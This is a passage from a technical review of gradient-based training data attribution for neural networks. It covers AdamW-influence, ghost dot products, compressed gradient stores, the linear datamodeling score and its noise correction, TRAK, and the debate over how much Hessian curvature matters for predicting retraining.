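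Deng and colleagues found that, for batches near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the samples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates they tested on MNIST. Few errors have time to accumulate over the remaining steps. Samples in the same batch also share the same parameters, scales and later updates, so many of the errors that do occur affect them similarly. Correlations for whole runs are much lower because they compare samples from different steps, including early ones with large accumulated errors.

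The last few samples have small true effects because training stops before momentum has applied most of their gradients. With the default settings, training applies only a tenth of the gradient from a sample in the final batch. A low score for one of these samples may therefore reflect its late position in training more than its content.

### Estimating the error for each sample

Checking a score directly requires repeating the rest of the training run without the sample. Deng and colleagues derive a proxy that instead estimates its error along the original run. For parameter $i$, the error added at step $t$ is roughly proportional to

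$$\eta_t\left(\frac{\|\delta\theta_t\|^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}+\frac{[H_t\,\delta\theta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}}\right).$$

Here $\hat v_{t,i}$ is the corrected second moment that the optimizer uses at step $t$. The first term reflects changes in curvature between the two runs, which also cause errors under SGD. The second term comes from Adam's changing scales. The full formula carries each step's error forward to the end of training, but in their tests, Deng and colleagues simply added up the errors.

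On the two MNIST networks, each at learning rates of $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-4}$, the proxy's rank correlation with the true size of the error in the parameter gap was between 0.83 and 0.89 across all 4,992 training samples. The proxy can therefore identify samples whose estimated parameter changes are likely to be far off, at least in small networks.

It is less clear how well the proxy distinguishes samples from the same step. Early samples have more steps in which to accumulate error, so part of the correlation may come only from when a sample was used in training. The proxy also estimates the error in the parameters, not in the score. A large parameter error does not change the score if it is perpendicular to the validation gradient, and a large absolute error may be small compared with the sample's effect.

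The formula also uses a constant in place of the rate at which curvature changes, so the balance between its two terms depends on the units of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 would divide the first term by 1,000 and leave the second unchanged, even though Adam would take almost exactly the same steps.

Deng and colleagues put the extra computation at one Hessian-vector product per step. That figure is for one sample, since the product involves that sample's own gap. Without a further shortcut, calculating the proxy for every sample in the 78-step MNIST run would take nearly 200,000 such products.

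### Tests on larger models and transfer to other runs

Llama 3.2-1B was the largest model in the original paper. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later tested AdamW-influence on models with up to seven billion parameters. They trained each model on 512 short blocks of Wikipedia text, removed 50 blocks one at a time and compared the scores with the resulting changes in loss. To save memory, most versions of AdamW-influence averaged scores from ten random subsets of the parameters. A dash means the method needed more memory than one GPU had.

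| Method | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW-influence, subsets of 512 parameters per layer | 0.680 | 0.526 | 0.437 |
| AdamW-influence, subsets of 8,192 per layer | 0.762 | 0.639 | 0.633 |
| AdamW-influence, all parameters | 0.845 | – | – |
| MAGIC | 0.833 | – | – |
| Influence function with approximate curvature (EK-FAC) | 0.664 | 0.434 | 0.402 |

The results show that the method can give useful rankings for a seven-billion-parameter model, but the conditions were easy, with only 16 updates per run and a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$. AdamW-influence matched MAGIC on GPT-2, so replacing the Hessian with outer products did no visible harm, though curvature has little effect over 16 small steps. The comparison didn't include SGD-influence, so it doesn't retest the benefit of matching the estimator to the optimizer.

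It is also not an independent replication, because the two papers share three authors. One result is lower than the original paper would suggest. Deng and colleagues reported 0.842 for GPT-2 at the same peak rate over 48 updates, also using ten random subsets of size 512. Liu and colleagues got only 0.680 with a run a third as long, which should have been easier. The experiments differ in the number of passes over the data, the validation samples and other details, so the reason for the drop is unclear.

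Liu and Li tested the underlying linear approximation on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced one batch's gradient with another's and followed the effect for eight steps. The first-order prediction gave the right sign for the largest effect in 65 of 72 cases. This supports the linear approximation over a few steps, but it doesn't test the AdamW-influence algorithm, because they estimated the first-order response numerically instead of using the recurrence above.

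All these tests measure effects within one run, and a ranking that is accurate for that run may not apply to another. Lee and colleagues scored the same training blocks in runs with different batch sizes, optimizers or damping, and the rankings had correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. Rankings from different random seeds agreed no better. The effects can be more stable over shorter periods. Liu and Li kept the starting point and the change to the gradient fixed but redrew the batches for the next 12 steps at random. In their two image classifiers, the ranking of effect sizes from a single redraw typically had a correlation of about 0.86 with the average ranking.

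## Computing the scores without storing every gradient

Nearly every score described so far needs each training sample's own gradient, which has as many entries as the model has parameters. For GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, one gradient takes about 0.5 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and the gradients for a batch of 16 take about 8 gigabytes. For a model with seven billion parameters, one gradient takes 28 gigabytes, and storing 270,000 of them would take about 7.6 petabytes.

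Ordinary training avoids this problem because it needs only the batch's average gradient. Backpropagation, which computes gradients layer by layer from the output back to the input, sums the samples' gradients as it goes and never forms them separately. Processing one sample at a time would produce the individual gradients, but it is slower because the GPU no longer works on many samples at once. Wang, Mittal and colleagues say it is slower by a factor of at least the batch size. That is closer to a worst case, because the total arithmetic is the same either way. The slowdown reaches the batch size only if the GPU takes as long to process one sample as the whole batch.

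### The ghost dot product

A score is a single number, and for many layers it can be computed without forming either gradient. Wang, Mittal and colleagues call this method the ghost dot product. They adapted it from ghost clipping, a technique from privacy-preserving training that finds the length of each sample's gradient.

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give the output $s=Wx$. Let $e$ be the gradient of the sample's loss with respect to $s$, which we can call the error. The weight $W_{kl}$ affects only output $k$, in proportion to input $l$, so the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is $e_kx_l$. The whole gradient is therefore the outer product $e\,x^{\top}$. For a second sample with input $x'$ and error $e'$, the dot product of the two gradients is

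$$\sum_{k,l}(e_kx_l)(e'_kx'_l)=(e\cdot e')\,(x\cdot x').$$

Backpropagation already produces the inputs and errors of every sample, so we only need to take two short dot products per layer and multiply them. Adding the results for all layers gives the dot product for the whole network.

We can check this with the earlier batch of two samples. Sample B had input $(1,1)$ and prediction error 1, and the validation example had input $(1,0.5)$ and error −1. The product of the errors is −1 and the dot product of the inputs is 1.5. Multiplying these gives −1.5, as in the earlier table.

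For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, computing each sample's gradient takes a million multiplications, and the dot product of two gradients takes another million. The ghost dot product takes 2,001 multiplications in total and requires storing only 2,000 numbers per sample instead of a million.

Other layers have similar shortcuts. The gradient of a bias term is the error. A word embedding acts like a linear layer whose input is 1 for the current word and 0 for all others, so the product of the inputs is 1 if the two words match and 0 if they don't. Normalization layers have so few parameters that forming their gradients directly takes little memory.

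### Sequences need a sum over token pairs

A language model applies the same weights at every token position, so a text's gradient is a sum of outer products, one per position. The dot product of two texts' gradients then includes every pair of positions:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j}(e_i\cdot e'_j)\,(x_i\cdot x'_j).$$

The number of token pairs grows with the square of the text's length, which can eliminate the savings. Two texts of 1,024 tokens have about a million pairs, so the ghost method needs 2.1 billion multiplications for the 1,000 by 1,000 layer, about as many as forming both gradients and multiplying them. In a batch of 16, forming the gradients takes only about half as many multiplications as the ghost method, because all 16 comparisons use the same validation gradient.

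Wang, Mittal and colleagues choose between the two methods based on memory use. For texts of $\tau$ tokens and a layer with $d_1$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs, they use the ghost method if $2\tau^2<d_1d_2$. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-2's 768 by 3,072 layers narrowly meet this condition, but its 768 by 768 layers do not. One line of the paper's derivation for sequences uses activations where it should use errors.

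The library dattri-LLM, by Liu and colleagues, instead estimates how many operations each method needs for each layer and picks the one that needs fewer. On Pythia-410M, it took at most 2.8% longer than the better of the two fixed methods. Always forming the gradients took 16–50% longer than the library did for texts of 32 to 512 tokens. At 2,048 tokens, always using the ghost method took about 17% longer.

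There is also an intermediate method, which forms the validation gradient but not the training gradients. If $R$ is the validation gradient for one layer, arranged as a matrix, a training text's score for that layer is

$$\sum_i e_i^{\top}R\,x_i.$$

This takes about as much arithmetic as computing the text's gradient, but it needs memory for only one gradient-sized matrix. It also splits the score by token position. These position scores don't measure the effect of training on a single token's loss, because the error at one position also includes the losses of later tokens that depend on that position.

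### One backward pass for training and validation

Computing the validation gradient at the current parameters would normally require a separate backward pass at every step. Wang, Mittal and colleagues avoid this by adding the validation example to the training batch and running backpropagation on the sum of the losses. Since each sample's error depends only on its own loss, one pass gives the inputs and errors for the training samples and the validation example.

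The validation example must not affect the parameter update. The program therefore rebuilds the training gradient by summing the outer products of the inputs and errors it already has for the training samples alone. This takes some extra matrix multiplications but no second backward pass.

The method requires the validation examples to be available during training, because it computes their gradients at the parameters of each step. If they arrive later, the scores can only be approximated from saved checkpoints. The samples in a batch must also not affect one another's outputs. Batch normalization breaks this condition, because it rescales each sample using averages over the whole batch.

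Validation examples also take up room in the batch. Adding one to a batch of 16 increases the work by about 6%, and adding 16 doubles it. With a large validation set, drawing a few examples at each step is a practical compromise, but it makes the scores noisier.

On GPT-2 with one A100 GPU, training with the first-order scores took hardly longer than ordinary training. Training with the second-order scores took about twice as long, because they need one more backward pass. One extra pass is enough for the whole batch because the Hessian multiplies the sum of the batch's gradients, which is the same for every sample.

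### How a frozen scale restores the shortcut for Adam

The exact Adam score requires forming each sample's gradient, because Adam's scales depend on the square of each gradient entry. The linearized score of Ding and colleagues avoids this by keeping the scales fixed.

The paper then applies the standard ghost dot product, but this can't work unchanged. Each weight has its own scale $A_{kl}$, and the sum

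$$\sum_{k,l}\frac{(e_kx_l)(e'_kx'_l)}{A_{kl}}$$

doesn't split into a product of errors and a product of inputs. The solution is to divide the validation gradient by the scales instead, and use the result as $R$ in the intermediate method above. In the earlier example with scales of 1 and 0.01, the validation gradient $(1,1)$ becomes $(1,100)$. Its dot products with the sample gradients $(0.5,0)$ and $(0,0.02)$ are 0.5 and 2, the same as when Adam's scales divide the sample gradients. The momentum term is the same for every sample, so it needs computing only once per step.

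LESS can't use this shortcut because its scales aren't fixed, so it has to form each sample's update direction.

Ding and colleagues measured speed and memory for GPT-2 Small on an A100, with batches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens:

| Training method | Samples per second | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW without scoring | 92.41 | 5,179.0 |
| AdamW with the fast Adam-aware score | 87.85 | 5,179.6 |
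| Separate gradient and Adam update for each sample | 25.58 | 12,965.0 |

Computing the fast score reduces throughput by 4.9%. The direct method is 3.6 times slower than ordinary training, compared with the 16 times that the batch size would suggest. It also uses an extra 7.8 gigabytes of memory, about as much as 16 separate gradients would occupy.

The overhead of the fast score may be higher in practice than in the benchmark. One extra text of 1,024 tokens adds 1.6 MB to the input of a single GPT-2 layer, even at two bytes per number, but peak memory rose by only 0.6 MB. So the batch probably didn't include a full-length validation text when memory use peaked.

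Speed-ups over the direct method are a poor way to compare papers. Wang, Mittal and colleagues report a speed-up of more than 30 times for SGD, while Ding and colleagues' figures imply one of 3.4 times for Adam. Both fast methods run close to the speed of ordinary training, so most of the difference probably comes from how each team implemented the direct method.

### Compressing gradients for later queries

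Often nobody knows during training which outputs will need explaining. In that case, an alternative is to store a compressed gradient for every training sample and compare it with new validation examples, or queries, as they arrive.

Xia and colleagues compress gradients in two stages for LESS. They first fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the model's weights and trains a pair of thin matrices added to each linear layer. For Llama-2-7B, this cuts the gradient to less than 2% of its full size, but the scores measure influence only through the added matrices. Each gradient may still have over 100 million entries, so the second stage multiplies it by a random matrix $\Pi$ to reduce it to 8,192 numbers.

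Random projection works because it preserves dot products on average. If $\Pi$ has $k$ rows and its entries are independently $+1/\sqrt k$ or $-1/\sqrt k$ with equal probability, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\Pi g)^{\top}(\Pi g')\big]=g^{\top}g'.$$

At two bytes per number, the 270,000 compressed gradients take 4.4 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 17.7 gigabytes for the four checkpoints that LESS uses. At four bytes per number, the total is 35.4 gigabytes. Building the store still requires a gradient for every sample at every checkpoint, about 1.1 million in all. After that, a new task requires only the gradients of its own examples.

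The projection adds random error to every comparison. For two nearly perpendicular gradients projected to $k$ dimensions, the typical error in their cosine similarity is about $1/\sqrt k$, or 0.011 for $k = 8{,}192$. That could easily reverse the ranking of two samples with true cosines of 0.02 and 0.03, but almost certainly not of two with cosines of 0.1 and 0.3. Quadrupling the number of dimensions halves the error.

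Guarantees that hold for every pair at once are much weaker. Nautival (2026), in *Traceprop*, derives an error bound of 0.21 for 100,000 samples and 4,096 dimensions. This is an absolute error for gradients scaled to length 1, although the paper calls it a 21% distortion. A true cosine of 0.05 could therefore be estimated as anything from −0.16 to 0.26. The bound covers the worst of about five billion pairs, whereas the typical error with 4,096 dimensions is only about 0.016.

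Adam's rescaling has to come before the projection because, as Liu and colleagues explain, Adam treats each parameter separately, while a random projection mixes them together. Keeping a random subset of the gradient's entries avoids this problem, because each remaining entry still belongs to a known parameter. It also cut the time AdamW-influence took to score 64 queries for GPT-2 from 1,137 seconds using all parameters to 28 seconds using ten subsets of 8,192 entries per layer. The faster version was less accurate, as the earlier comparison with retraining showed.

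### Smaller projections and smaller stores

The projection matrix can itself be too large to store. Compressing the million entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 layer's gradient to 4,096 numbers would require a matrix with about four billion entries. Several tools instead project the inputs and errors separately, using two small random matrices $Q$ and $P$:

$$\sum_i (Pe_i)(Qx_i)^{\top}.$$

If each matrix reduces 1,000 numbers to 64, the result again has 4,096 entries, but the two matrices together have only 128,000. They also make it possible to get this result without computing the full gradient.

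With a large training set, reading the stored gradients can take longer than comparing them. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) scored 1,000 queries against 233,000 training examples for GPT-2. The existing method LoGRA took 211 seconds and spent 96% of that time loading gradients. They approximated each layer's compressed gradient by a single outer product of two vectors, which reduces a 64 by 64 matrix from 4,096 numbers to 128. This cut the time to 11 seconds, and a curvature calculation that needs less compute reduced it to 7.

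The approximation loses some information, since a text's gradient is a sum of many outer products. But with the same amount of storage, Li, Le and colleagues got better results from larger projections with the approximation than from smaller projections without it. They used the method on models with up to 70 billion parameters and stores of up to 3.8 million examples. Their score includes an approximate inverse Hessian, so it isn't Hessian-free in the sense of dropping curvature, but the storage method works just as well for plain dot products.

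### Collecting gradients while the model trains

Building a store after training takes at least one extra pass over the data. Traceprop instead compresses each sample's gradient during the backward pass that training already runs. It also collects the statistics for K-FAC, the layer-by-layer Hessian approximation, so users can compute scores with or without curvature.

Nautival measured the extra training time for LoRA fine-tuning on an A100 and compared it with the fastest setting of LogIX, a tool that can also record gradients during training.

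| Model | Traceprop | LogIX |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.3% | 27.0% |

For the smaller model, recording gradients accounted for 0.9 percentage points of Traceprop's overhead, and the curvature statistics accounted for most of the rest. The two rows don't show how overhead grows with model size, because the larger model also used lower numerical precision. Traceprop compressed each layer's gradient severely, to an 8 by 8 matrix. Larger matrices would preserve dot products better but take more time and storage.

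Gradients collected this way provide only one of the two gradients in each TracIn dot product, which compares a sample's gradient with the validation gradient at the same step. If the validation data arrives after training and there are no saved checkpoints, its gradient can be computed only at the final parameters, and the dot product is then the one Hydra uses. Data value embeddings use the same kind of record but also account for the steps between the sample's update and the end of training.

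dattri-LLM can also collect gradients from an existing training program without changes to its training loop. In a test with Llama-3.2-1B and batches of 8, an ordinary step took 89 milliseconds. Scoring the batch against one validation example and discarding the lower-scoring half raised this to 146 milliseconds, or 64% longer. That is far more than the 5% in Ding and colleagues' benchmark, partly because it includes the selection step as well as the scoring.

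The library's largest tests used a 110-billion-parameter model. On four H200 GPUs, the library computed gradient dot products for 6.9 512-token training texts per second. At that rate, a million texts would take about 40 hours. These runs used a fixed model, so they don't show how much the method would slow training at that size.

The table compares the main options. Costs from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the models, hardware and batch sizes differ.

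| Method | What must be stored | When the validation set must be known | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order In-Run Data Shapley, SGD | Current batch's inputs and errors | During training | Close to ordinary training time on GPT-2 |
| Second-order In-Run Data Shapley, SGD | Current batch's inputs and errors | During training | About twice the ordinary training time |
| Adam-aware In-Run Data Shapley | Current batch's inputs and errors, plus Adam's averages | During training | 4.9% lower throughput on GPT-2 Small |
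| TracInCP | A few checkpoints | Any time after training | One gradient per sample at each checkpoint |
| LESS | 8,192 numbers per sample at each checkpoint | Any time after building the store | Warm-up training, then one gradient per sample at each of four checkpoints |
| LoRIF | Two short vectors per layer for each sample, plus curvature data | Any time after building the store | One gradient per sample, then 7 seconds for 1,000 queries on GPT-2 |
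| Traceprop | A small matrix per layer for each use of a sample | Any time after training | 2.6% more training time at 1 billion parameters, 11.3% at 6.9 billion |
| Data value embeddings | Compressed gradients from every step | Any time after training | A backward calculation through the stored steps |

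## How well the scores predict retraining

Scores can only show how a model would have turned out with different training data if they predict the result of retraining. The tests against trajectory-specific leave-one-out stayed within one run and kept every later batch the same. Retraining from scratch is a harder test because it can also change the starting parameters and the order of the data. Gradient dot products have mostly predicted its results poorly.

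### Why the standard test removes half the data

The effect of removing one sample is usually far smaller than the difference between two runs on identical data, so leave-one-out retraining, the obvious check on influence scores, is noisy. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured that difference in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* by training ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on 300 random halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 random seeds for each half. For a typical test image, the seed caused 3.43 times as much variance in the model's output as the choice of half did.

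If the effects of different samples add up, the variance across random halves of $n$ samples is about $n/4$ times the variance of the single-sample effects. By this rough calculation, with 50,000 images, the seed noise in one run is about 207 times as large as a typical image's effect. Reducing the noise to the size of that effect would take about 86,000 runs with the image and another 86,000 without it. Some images have much larger effects, and leave-one-out retraining can realistically detect only those.

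The linear datamodeling score (LDS) gets around this by removing many samples at once. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced it as a test for attribution methods. It has four steps:

1. Draw $M$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, all of the same size and usually half of it.
2. Train several models on each subset and average their outputs on a test example. Call the average $F(S_j)$.
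3. Predict each outcome by adding up the scores of the samples in the subset, $G(S_j)=\sum_{z\in S_j}\mathrm{score}(z)$.
4. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between $G(S_j)$ and $F(S_j)$ across the subsets, then average it over many test examples.

Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, five models per subset and 2,000 test examples. For classifiers, the output is the log-odds of the correct label, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the label's predicted probability. The effects of training samples on this quantity are closer to additive than their effects on the loss.

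If predictions and outcomes are roughly normally distributed, an LDS of 0.5 means the scores order about 67% of subset pairs correctly. An LDS of 0.05 means about 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

LDS does not measure errors in the scale or zero point of the scores. In the earlier example of fitting a mean to 100 samples, the classical formula predicts only half of the true shift when 50 samples are removed, but the correlation is still perfect because the factor is the same for every subset. All subsets have the same size, so adding a constant to every score changes every prediction equally. The constant could make every sample appear helpful, or every sample appear harmful, without changing the LDS.

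### How training noise lowers the reported values

Averaging five models per subset doesn't remove the seed noise completely. The remaining noise has nothing to do with the attribution scores, so it leaves their covariance with the outcomes unchanged on average. But it increases the variance of the outcomes, which lowers the correlation. If $\lambda$ is the ratio of noise variance to true variance across subsets and $R$ is the number of runs per subset, then for the ordinary Pearson correlation

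$$\text{measured correlation}=\frac{\text{true correlation}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}.$$

Vary and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ for three common test settings. The QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Data and model | Noise ratio $\lambda$ | Share of the true correlation left with one run | With five runs |
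|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

Because results vary between seeds, even a perfect method could reach a correlation of only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 with five runs per subset. Rank correlations shrink by almost the same factor. This noise doesn't change which method scores highest on a given set of retrained models, but it makes comparisons between datasets misleading. ResNet-9's results varied much more between seeds than those of BERT and GPT-2, possibly because it started from random weights and they started from pretrained ones.

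The correction requires at least two runs per subset because it estimates the noise variance from the spread between runs on the same subset. Subtracting $1/R$ of the noise variance, where $R$ is the number of runs per subset, from the variance of the subset averages gives an estimate of the true variance, which is used to compute the correlation. On CIFAR-10, two runs per subset with the correction gave a much less biased estimate than 20 runs without it. The correction can also reproduce the usual five-run LDS, including its noise, with between a fifth and half of the retraining.

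Using a limited number of subsets introduces a smaller bias. For weak correlations between normally distributed quantities, the expected rank correlation from $M$ subsets is too low by a fraction of about $1/(M+1)$, which is 1% for 100 subsets and 20% for four. Averaging over thousands of test examples reduces random error but does not reduce this bias. After removing it, Vary and colleagues needed 32 subsets to match the accuracy that had required 96.

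Even a fully corrected LDS measures how well the scores agree with the average outcome over seeds. It doesn't show how well they explain one particular trained model.

### Dot products in the TRAK comparisons

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced together with LDS, approximates a trained classifier by a logistic regression whose input features are the network's gradients. Let $\phi(z)$ be the gradient of the correct label's log-odds for sample $z$, compressed by a random projection, and let $\Phi$ be the matrix with one such gradient per training sample. For a test example $z'$, the score from one model is

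$$\phi(z')^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\phi(z)\,(1-p_z),$$

where $p_z$ is the probability that the model gives to $z$'s correct label. The full method combines these quantities over several models.

Apart from the matrix in the middle, this is a gradient dot product. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p_z)$ times the gradient of the log-odds, so any dot product that uses the gradient of the loss on $z$ already includes the factor $1-p_z$. The matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ is a sum of gradient outer products and substitutes for the Hessian. Its inverse gives less weight to directions in which many training samples have large gradients.

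The table gives each method's LDS, followed in brackets by the number of trained models it used. CIFAR-2 contains only the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. Datamodels fit the scores directly to the results of retraining on thousands of subsets.

| Data and model | TracIn | Influence functions (LiSSA) | TRAK | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 | 0.056 (100) | – | 0.203 (5) | 0.162 (1,000) |
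| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 0.056 (20) | 0.037 (1) | 0.271 (20) | 0.199 (5,000) |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.077 (1) | 0.114 (1) | 0.416 (10) | 0.344 (20,000) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.008 (1) | 0.037 (20) | 0.188 (100) | 0.145 (30,000) |

TracIn was nearly useless for predicting these retraining results. On ImageNet, its score was barely distinguishable from zero. Replacing dot products with cosine similarity made almost no difference, and using more checkpoints didn't help much.

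The CIFAR-10 and QNLI models follow the training recipes used by Vary and colleagues, so their noise ratios give a rough correction. It raises TracIn's score on CIFAR-10 from 0.056 to about 0.07 and TRAK's from 0.271 to about 0.35, but hardly changes the QNLI scores. Retraining noise therefore accounts for about half of the apparent gap between TRAK's results on the two datasets, but it does not explain TracIn's failure.

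The comparison favored TRAK in some ways. On QNLI and ImageNet, TRAK averaged over many models, while TracIn used one. TracIn's gradients also had 500 to 1,000 dimensions after projection, compared with 4,000 to 20,000 for TRAK. The influence functions used only the last layer's gradients, because including other layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory.

A separate experiment on CIFAR-2 avoids most of these problems. Park and colleagues removed one part of TRAK at a time while keeping the same 2,000-dimensional projection. The complete method had an LDS of 0.499, higher than in the table because the setup was different. The LDS fell to 0.391 without the factor $1-p_z$ and to 0.056 without the inverse matrix. This is strong evidence that the dot product did poorly here mainly because it ignores curvature, and that averaging over models can't make up for that.

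The same pattern holds for individual scores. Across the CIFAR-10 training images with nonzero datamodel weights, TracIn's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.00 with those weights. TRAK with 100 models reached a modest 0.26.

### Why further training gives a different answer

*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) considers users who have only a finished model, such as one downloaded from the internet. Because they can't rerun the original training, the paper proposes comparing the scores with the effect of further training. The finished model is trained further, once on all the data and once without the sample, and the two results are compared. This measures how sensitive the finished model is to the sample, whereas retraining from scratch measures what the sample contributed.

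The researchers tested both references on two small regression datasets, one on concrete strength and one on the energy efficiency of buildings. For further training, they left out 100 samples one at a time and averaged each result over 100 random data orders. They also subtracted the average change over all the left-out samples, because a network that hasn't converged keeps changing even when no sample is removed.

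The gradient scores were nearly uncorrelated with the effects of leave-one-out retraining from scratch but agreed much better with the effects of further training. The dot product was among the best methods at first, but its agreement declined as training continued. Influence functions that solved for the inverse Hessian iteratively were more stable but never agreed as closely as the dot product did at its best.

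The finite sum used in SOURCE explains this pattern, because it changes from the dot product to the influence function as training gets longer. Near a minimum, leaving out $z$ for $K$ steps of further training at learning rate $\eta$ moves the parameters, in a direction with curvature $h$, by about

$$\frac1n\cdot\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}$$

times the sample's gradient in that direction.

The earlier example, with validation gradient $(1,1)$, sample gradient $(3,-1)$ and curvatures 10 and 1, shows how much the answers can differ. The learning rate is 0.01, and the values omit the factor $1/n$.

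| Steps of further training | Contribution of first direction | Contribution of second direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.030 | −0.010 | +0.02 |
| 10 | 0.195 | −0.096 | +0.10 |
| 50 | 0.298 | −0.395 | −0.10 |
| 500 | 0.300 | −0.993 | −0.69 |

The sample looks helpful for the first 34 steps and harmful after that. Both answers are correct, because the effect of leaving out the sample changes with the length of further training.

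For a strictly convex loss, training further for long enough and retraining from scratch end at the same minimum, but neural networks don't have this guarantee. Further training starts from a model that has already learned from the sample, and may stay near a solution the sample helped it reach. A fresh run can end at a different solution for reasons unrelated to the sample. The near-zero correlation with leave-one-out retraining could also come partly from noise in the retraining results, so it doesn't prove the scores contain no information about retraining.

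Agreement with further training was much lower for larger models. Wei and colleagues left out 50 samples each from CIFAR-10 and from SST-2, a collection of film reviews on which they had fine-tuned BERT. For SST-2, almost all the true effects were close to zero, with one or two large exceptions per test example, and the dot products didn't reproduce this pattern well. Further training is therefore the better reference for a dot product from a finished model, but the dot product still can't reliably replace it.

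TRAK with a single model predicted further training poorly, despite its success on LDS. The difference may come from using one model instead of many, as well as from the change of target.

### The dispute over curvature

The TRAK experiment seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who argue that simple dot products can outperform methods that approximate the inverse Hessian. Their main evidence comes from removing mislabelled images, where the final-model dot product did slightly better on average than LiSSA.

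Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, tested how curvature affects LDS. They used 1,617 tiny images of handwritten digits and networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. Each setting required about 5,000 retrained networks, from 100 subsets with 50 seeds each. They compared the Hessian with four increasingly rough approximations:

- **Gauss-Newton** leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the parameters.
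- **Block-diagonal Gauss-Newton** also ignores interactions between layers.
- **EK-FAC** replaces each layer's block with a matrix built from two smaller ones, then corrects its scale in each direction.
- **K-FAC** omits the scale correction.

More accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS. The full Hessian scored about as high as Gauss-Newton or higher, and block-diagonal Gauss-Newton, EK-FAC and K-FAC followed in that order. The differences between methods shrank as the networks approached convergence and grew with the number of layers.

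The size of a curvature error was a poor guide to its effect on attribution. In an eight-layer network trained for ten epochs, switching from the Hessian to Gauss-Newton accounted for only 3.5% of the total curvature error between the Hessian and K-FAC, but 72% of the total fall in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, the switch accounted for only 5% of the fall. The term that Gauss-Newton omits from the Hessian is multiplied by the model's errors on the training samples, so it shrinks as the model fits them better.

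Hong and colleagues didn't test the plain dot product, so their ranking doesn't settle the dispute by itself. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, provide a closer test. They used a new method called ASTRA to solve

$$(G+\lambda I)\,u=\nabla L_V,$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix and $\lambda$ is the damping. ASTRA starts with the EK-FAC estimate of $u$. It then repeatedly measures how far $(G+\lambda I)u$ is from the validation gradient and uses EK-FAC to turn the difference into a correction. EK-FAC thus speeds up the calculation without limiting its final accuracy.

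Influence functions computed with ASTRA reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 when averaged over several models. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, averaging gave 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. ASTRA also beat TracIn and TRAK in most of the settings tested. An LDS of 0.6 corresponds to ordering about 71% of pairs of training subsets correctly, so predictions of how retraining will turn out are still quite uncertain.

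The same paper explains why LiSSA often does poorly. LiSSA commonly starts from the validation gradient, which gives the dot product score, and gradually accounts for curvature over thousands of iterations. Stopping after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ is roughly equivalent to adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping. With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 iterations, the extra damping is 0.1. In a direction with curvature 0.001, the inverse should be 1,000, but the extra damping reduces it to about 10.

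Low-curvature directions carry much of the information about retraining. On two image datasets, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues tracked LDS for one test example as the calculation progressed. LDS kept rising after the high-curvature directions had converged, as the low-curvature directions became more accurate. Restricting the scores to high-curvature directions lowered LDS.

The two sides of the dispute therefore tested different things. Yang and colleagues showed that a dot product can find enough bad labels to be useful, and that a poor approximation of the inverse Hessian can be worse than none. Their result doesn't show that predicting retraining is possible without accurate curvature, because even self-influence, which uses no validation data, did well on their task. The LDS results don't test whether the dot product correctly separates helpful from harmful samples, because LDS doesn't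 depend on where zero falls among the scores. Koh and Liang's digit classifier remains the clearest evidence against relying on the dot product's sign.

### How fragile influence functions are

Influence functions are not a reliable standard for judging dot products. Basu, Pope and Feizi reported in 2021 that influence functions became less accurate in deeper and wider networks and in those trained without weight decay. As Wei and colleagues note, those experiments compared the estimates with the results of further training, not retraining from scratch, so the inaccuracy isn't limited to predicting the results of retraining.

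The effect of width is less clear than that of depth. Zhang and Zhang found in 2022 that influence functions became more accurate in wider two-layer networks, whose outputs are closer to linear in the parameters. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, adding depth clearly lowered LDS, while changing width had a smaller effect.

Part of the apparent fragility comes from the tests. Hong and colleagues cite two papers on this point. Epifano and coauthors attribute some of the fragility to how earlier studies chose and evaluated their examples, and *Distributional Training Data Attribution* traces much of the leave-one-out error to randomness in initialization and training. ASTRA's results show that calculating the inverse inaccurately also contributed. Even so, someone applying a standard influence-function program to a large network has little reason to assume it will predict retraining well.

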